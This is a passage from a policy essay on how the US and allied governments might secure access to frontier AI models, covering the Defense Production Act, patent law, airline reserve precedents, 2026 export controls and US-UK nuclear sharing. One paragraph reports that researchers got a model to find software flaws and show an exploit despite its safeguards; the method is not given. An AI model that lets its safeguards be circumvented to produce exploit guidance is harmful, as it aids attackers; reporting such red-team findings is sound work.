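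The president can use the Act to put government orders ahead of a company's other work, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls queue-jumping in Lawfare. Using this power on Anthropic would give the government the same product as other customers, only sooner. Agencies regularly use it for defence purchases, including software. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. This broader power has gone largely untested since the Korean War, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

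The Trump administration has used the Act aggressively elsewhere. On March 13, 2026, the Energy Department ordered Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, to resume pumping and transporting oil in California (Dodge and Tucker, 2026, *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*). State regulators had kept Sable's pipeline shut after a 2015 oil spill, and days before the order the Justice Department had issued an opinion that the Act could override state law. The government therefore claims the power to make a company operate its facilities, as well as to decide which customers it serves first. But Sable had been trying to restart the pipeline for years, so the order did not test what happens when a company resists.

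*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that whether the Act applies depends on what the government demands. The table applies that idea to the kinds of access agencies might want. The ratings are rough because courts have not settled how the Act applies to AI models.

| Demand | How well the Act fits |
|---|---|
| Faster service from a model on public sale | Well |
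| A model that only selected partners can buy | Fairly well, at least up to the amount already sold |
| A model that only the company's staff use | Poorly under current rules |
| A new version without trained refusals | Worst, because the product doesn't exist yet |

The third row describes guaranteed government use. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. An internal model appears to fit this exception exactly. The exception comes from the department's rules, not the Act, so an administration could try to remove it or use the allocation power instead. The company would almost certainly sue. A supplier may also refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could argue that its limits on surveillance and weapons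 are among those terms.

The fourth row matters if a company delivers a model that refuses the agency's requests. Jones Walker distinguishes between making a company provide a product and making it change the product's safety design. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, argues that in practice officials could not specify exactly what they wanted the company to build, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its other abilities.

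The essay also warns that coercion could destroy what the government wants. In its scenario, the company complies slowly, senior researchers leave, investors lose confidence and the best models come from somewhere else. This may be too pessimistic about guaranteed use. A right that applied equally to every US lab would give researchers less reason to move to a rival, and supplying an existing model is far less intrusive than retraining one against the developers' wishes. The essay is more convincing about one-off orders, because an agency that compels delivery of a single model will find it outdated within a few months and have to start again.

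The penalties are also weak. A person who wilfully disobeys a priority order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that earns billions of dollars, though executives might take prison more seriously.

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used another part of the Act, its information-gathering powers, to make developers report on the training and testing of very large models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's order suggests that the government could use the Act to find out that an internal model exists, which it must do before it can use the model. But Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacks the authority to compel testing and should rely on voluntary arrangements through CAISI and CISA.

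### Patents and publicly funded inventions

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the US government may use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but can't get a court order to stop the use. Contractors who make the invention for the government have the same protection. In the late 1950s and the 1960s, the military used this law to buy cheaper foreign versions of patented drugs, including the antibiotic tetracycline.

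The law is a useful model for handling price disputes because the government can use the invention first and argue about payment later. Any delay hurts the owner. Hughes Aircraft sued in 1973 over a patented way of controlling satellites and waited more than 20 years for an award of over $100 million. Congress could take the same approach to AI models, but require interim payments so that the company didn't have to wait decades.

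The comparison with patents is otherwise weak. A patent describes the invention publicly, so the government can have someone else make it, but a lab keeps its weights secret, and permission to use them is useless without a copy or access to the lab's service. A model may also be protected as a trade secret, which this law doesn't cover. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it takes or discloses them. A guarantee would therefore need a separate duty to deliver the model and a way to set compensation.

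The government has stronger rights in inventions it paid for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can own patents on inventions they make with federal research money, but the government keeps a permanent licence to use those inventions without paying royalties. It had similar rights under many earlier research contracts. In 1966, the US Court of Claims ruled that the government could use a patented crash helmet without paying, because the invention was closely tied to research the military had funded.

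Private investors and customers paid for nearly all the training of today's frontier models, so a licence based on government funding would rarely apply. Under its agreement with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon paid to bring AI into the department. Even if Anthropic had invented something patentable during that work, the government would have gained rights in that invention, not in Claude as a whole. The licence also covers only the use of an invention and doesn't oblige anyone to deliver weights.

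Still, the government could strengthen the comparison by paying for part of a future model. It could help fund a training run, or offer federal land and electricity for a data centre, on condition that agencies get operational use from the first day. Unlike a compulsory order, this would apply only to companies that accepted the deal. The condition would have to cover every model the company trained with that support, or the company could use public help for one model and keep a better one private.

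### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet

Through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, the US military can call on commercial airlines when it runs short of transport planes. Airlines join by contract, promising aircraft and crews for an emergency, and in return can compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business. The government doesn't have to own planes it rarely needs, and the airlines know in advance what it may ask of them.

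The Pentagon has activated the fleet three times, for the Gulf War, the invasion of Iraq and the evacuation of Afghanistan. In August 2021 it called up 18 aircraft from six airlines. They carried evacuees onward from safer airports and did not fly into Kabul, which left military planes free for the dangerous part of the journey.

This is a good pattern for computing power. An AI company could promise enough machines to run 10,000 agents within a day of a call-up, in exchange for a share of ordinary government work. Agencies would pay for a small service every day, and for the large reserve only when they used it. Like an airline, the company could keep operating its own equipment, so the government wouldn't need to train staff to run it.

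The fleet is a poor precedent for access to an unreleased model. The military knows what an airliner can do and can hire one from several competing companies, while only one company may have the best model, and officials may not know it exists. An airline also gains no special power over the government by keeping a plane to itself. The military calls up planes after officials have recognised an emergency, but agencies need the model beforehand to find the flaws that insiders could exploit. And airlines join voluntarily, so under the same terms executives who meant to misuse a model could stay out.

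## Should allied governments or an international body have access too?

A US guarantee would probably name only American agencies, so other governments would still depend on American companies for the strongest models and on American officials for permission to use them. Both proved unreliable in 2026. In June, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for more than two weeks. In September, the White House asked American labs to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them.

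### Three sets of recipients

The table compares access for the lab's home government alone, for that government and a group of allies, and for that government and a multilateral body working alongside it.

| Recipients | Whose power access would check | Who could withdraw it | Who would have to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government | Lab insiders | The company, or the government's own leaders | Staff of one government, with one vetting system |
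| Home government and allies | Lab insiders and, to some extent, the home government | The company or the home government | Staff of several governments, each with its own vetting |
| Home government and a multilateral body | Lab insiders, the home government and, to a lesser extent, each member | The company or the home government; members could also block the body's work | The body's staff, and every member that sees its findings |

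The home government can cut off access under all three options, because the company has to obey its laws. An ally could avoid this only by holding a copy of the model on its own soil, and even then the home government could block access to the next model.

Each new group of users increases the risk of misuse, though perhaps less than one might expect, because thousands of lab employees already have access to the models. Suppose 5,000 lab staff can use a model, and each has an independent 0.01% chance per year of misusing it or helping someone steal it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%. Adding 500 US officials raises it to 42%, and adding 500 more from each of five allies raises it to 55%. Replacing the allied officials with a multilateral body of 100 staff lowers it to 43%. These numbers are invented, and foreign spies might find some allied agencies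 easier to infiltrate than a lab. But a small pooled staff would probably add much less risk than a separate team in every country.

### Why a home-government guarantee could make others more dependent

Some repairs that US agencies made with early access would help other countries too. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and much of the world runs the same software. However, US agencies won't search software that other governments wrote for themselves, such as a Danish government payroll system.

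The guarantee would assure the US government of an advantage over other states that it now has only if the labs allow it. American trade negotiators, for example, could plan their strategy with a better model than their European counterparts had. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that domestic law limits what a lab can do, but no authority enforces rules between states. A US guarantee would strengthen the check on labs but add none on the United States. The institute argues that even a benevolent country with a monopoly on the most advanced AI would make every other country's sovereignty conditional.

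### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

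The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. If so, the order denied foreign adversaries little that they couldn't get elsewhere. But officials had to decide quickly, and they feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence could use the models.

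The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Since 2009 it had issued three opinions that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote use. An American customer with employees in Canada sued and might have won, but a foreign agency that suddenly loses access to a model can't wait for a ruling.

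On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners, so they had to wait longer than the first American partners. Commerce can restrict access again whenever it sees fit (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

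The NSA also lost some of its access, because the teams that attack its own networks to find weaknesses had Mythos through Project Glasswing, according to an official cited by DiMolfetta.

### How allies responded

British prime minister Keir Starmer lobbied Washington for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said Europe wanted to avoid "risky dependencies" on a single company or country (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

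Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, that month discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, according to the Grenada Chronicle. They disclosed few details. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said any solution should not discriminate against partners.

The cut-off was short, and nobody has shown that it led to a successful attack on an ally. A longer one could do more damage. A government without American models could use open ones, but it would be roughly six to nine months behind lab insiders in cyber abilities, including the two months by which the public trails lab staff.

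Some allies have started looking for alternatives to American models. According to RUSI, a British coalition that includes the arms manufacturer BAE Systems plans to design what it calls a fully sovereign frontier model, though the model would face the same high costs as a publicly built American one. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* compares the embargo to the 2013 revelations about PRISM, an American surveillance programme, which led foreign customers to look for non-American technology. Allies that turn to Chinese models instead may only replace dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

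### Britain's testers lose early access

AISI's access depended on the goodwill of the labs and the White House. In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1 without letting the institute test it first (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). This had never happened with an Anthropic model before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company gave no public explanation. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that week.

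Later that month the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, September 25). On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (The Straits Times (2026), *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

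The White House interrupted the arrangement with just a request, whereas the June controls had required a formal order. The interruption was brief and affected only testing. But if British officials had been relying on each new model to repair hospital networks, a similar request could have left those networks exposed while lab staff kept using the model.

### Which foreign governments have operational use?

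Canada is the clearest case. On June 2, AI minister Evan Solomon confirmed that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had access to Mythos Preview, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. Solomon said it would help the country's defenders understand vulnerabilities, test systems and protect government services. Those are operational uses, but Canada got the model about two months after Anthropic's first partners, and even longer after Anthropic's own staff. The June order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so Canada presumably kept access to Mythos Preview.

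The organisations that joined Glasswing with Canada's cyber centre came from more than 15 countries. Some may be government agencies, but Anthropic did not publish a full list. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, US officials now approve the partners in both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, so a foreign agency needs the White House's agreement as well as the company's to join. Britain's publicly known access is for testing.

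The European Union has mainly sought access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access to Mythos. The Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, offered the Commission access to OpenAI's new model and began contacting member states about defending their institutions and utilities (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Using the model to defend utilities would be operational use, but it is unclear whether any member state accepted the offer.

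In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access. They then had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model (Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). In September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of release (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*), and had probably finished training Mythos 5.2.

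The EU has a firmer legal right to test models than Britain has. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. But the Act doesn't entitle ENISA or a national agency to use a model for its own work. It also mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU, so it may not cover one that stays inside an American lab.

### Nuclear sharing between the US and Britain

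Britain has lost and regained access to a powerful American technology before. Its scientists did much of the early work showing that an atomic bomb was feasible, but by early 1943 the Americans had largely stopped sharing results with them. Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt restored cooperation in a secret agreement signed in Quebec on August 19, 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against third parties or giving them information about it. British scientists joined the American project, including the design work at Los Alamos.

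On paper, Britain had both access and a veto over American use of the bomb. But the agreement depended heavily on the two men who signed it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, Churchill lost an election that July, and most members of Congress had never heard of their deal. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then barred the government from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country, including Britain.

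British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained before the cut-off. Ministers decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led its design. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952. It had given up its veto in 1948 in return for a limited exchange of information.

Full nuclear cooperation between the United States and Britain resumed only after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957 and the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed the US government. On July 2, 1958, Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to allow more sharing with allies that had made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, in practice only Britain. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Most of it ends only if both sides agree. Either side can stop exchanging information, but only at the end of a fixed term and with a year's notice.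 In 2024 they removed the expiry date from the provisions on transfers of materials and equipment, the last part that had one.

Once Congress had authorised access, a new president could no longer undo it alone. An AI agreement could copy the notice period. If Commerce had been required to give allies even 90 days' notice in June, they would have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout the dispute, though a real security flaw would also have stayed open to them for longer. The law could allow an immediate suspension in an emergency and require the suspension to lapse unless a court or Congress extended it.

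Britain also had weapons designs to trade. Few allies have a comparable AI lab, but some control things that American labs need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Lowy Institute suggests that Australia could use its minerals and renewable energy as leverage. An ally with something to withhold is harder to cut off, though threatening to withhold it could damage the alliance.

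The comparison is weakest on what a country keeps when access ends. Knowledge of how to make a bomb remained useful for decades, but an agency that uses a model over the internet keeps only the repairs it has made and its staff's experience when the service stops. A sealed copy of the model on a British government computer would be closer to the 1958 agreement, but it would be months out of date long before Britain could build a replacement. Britain took six years after the 1946 Act to test a bomb, while insiders' lead in AI is about two months.

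### The case for wider sharing

Allied agencies are a useful check because the American president can't dismiss their staff. If a president and a lab's executives plotted together, US agencies might keep quiet, but British or Canadian officials who noticed suspicious activity could warn Congress or the press. Allied agencies could also use the model to repair their own networks, which would protect them from American spying as well as from lab insiders. Wider sharing would therefore restrain the US government, which gives it a reason to refuse.

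A president who wanted to use AI against an ally could cut off the ally's access first. A notice period would help only if the company ignored an illegal order to switch the model off. According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. AI companies could make the same promise, but a court case might take too long, so allies would be safer with a copy of the model they could run themselves.

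Wider sharing would also give labs and allies clearer rules. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes American policy as shifting towards ad hoc government control. RUSI wants governments and labs to agree on published criteria for access, including who counts as a trusted partner and what triggers a review. It suggests familiar security principles, such as limiting users to the access they need and setting time limits. A lab could then resist pressure from one government by pointing to terms that every government had accepted.

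### The case against: security and speed

The America First Policy Institute argues that the government must put the security of Americans first. Each additional country with access is also another possible route for theft. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, came with the British team, and the Americans had relied on British vetting. His arrest in 1950 helped end talks on closer cooperation. However, excluding the British would not have kept the secret, because American citizens at Los Alamos, including Theodore Hall, were also spying for the Soviets.

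Besides theft, another danger is misuse by the ally itself. Allies spy on one another, and an allied agency with a strong hacking model could use it against American companies or its own citizens. The lab could limit this by supplying the model as a monitored service and requiring the recipient to search for weaknesses only in systems it owned. But monitoring would reveal the ally's weaknesses to an American company, which is presumably why the EU cared how much access Anthropic could get to its systems.

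The objection about speed is strongest for a multilateral body. If 20 members each independently have a 95% chance of approving a new model within a week, the chance that all 20 do is only 36%. ENISA waited three months for Mythos, which is longer than insiders' usual lead over the public. But ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra quickly, so a multilateral recipient can be fast when the company is willing. Members could agree on the terms once and have each successor model delivered automatically unless a majority objected.

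Close allies are therefore better suited than a large international body to use the models' hacking abilities operationally. Canada already has a cyber centre that can find and repair flaws, and it shares intelligence with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. A body open to every country would include Russia and China, whose military intelligence the June order was meant to keep away from the models.

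A multilateral body could still help countries that never get access to a model. It could have a small vetted staff use the model to find vulnerabilities in the open-source software that governments share, then send the fixes to everyone at once. This could protect a hundred governments while only the body's staff had access, though it wouldn't protect the systems each country builds for itself.
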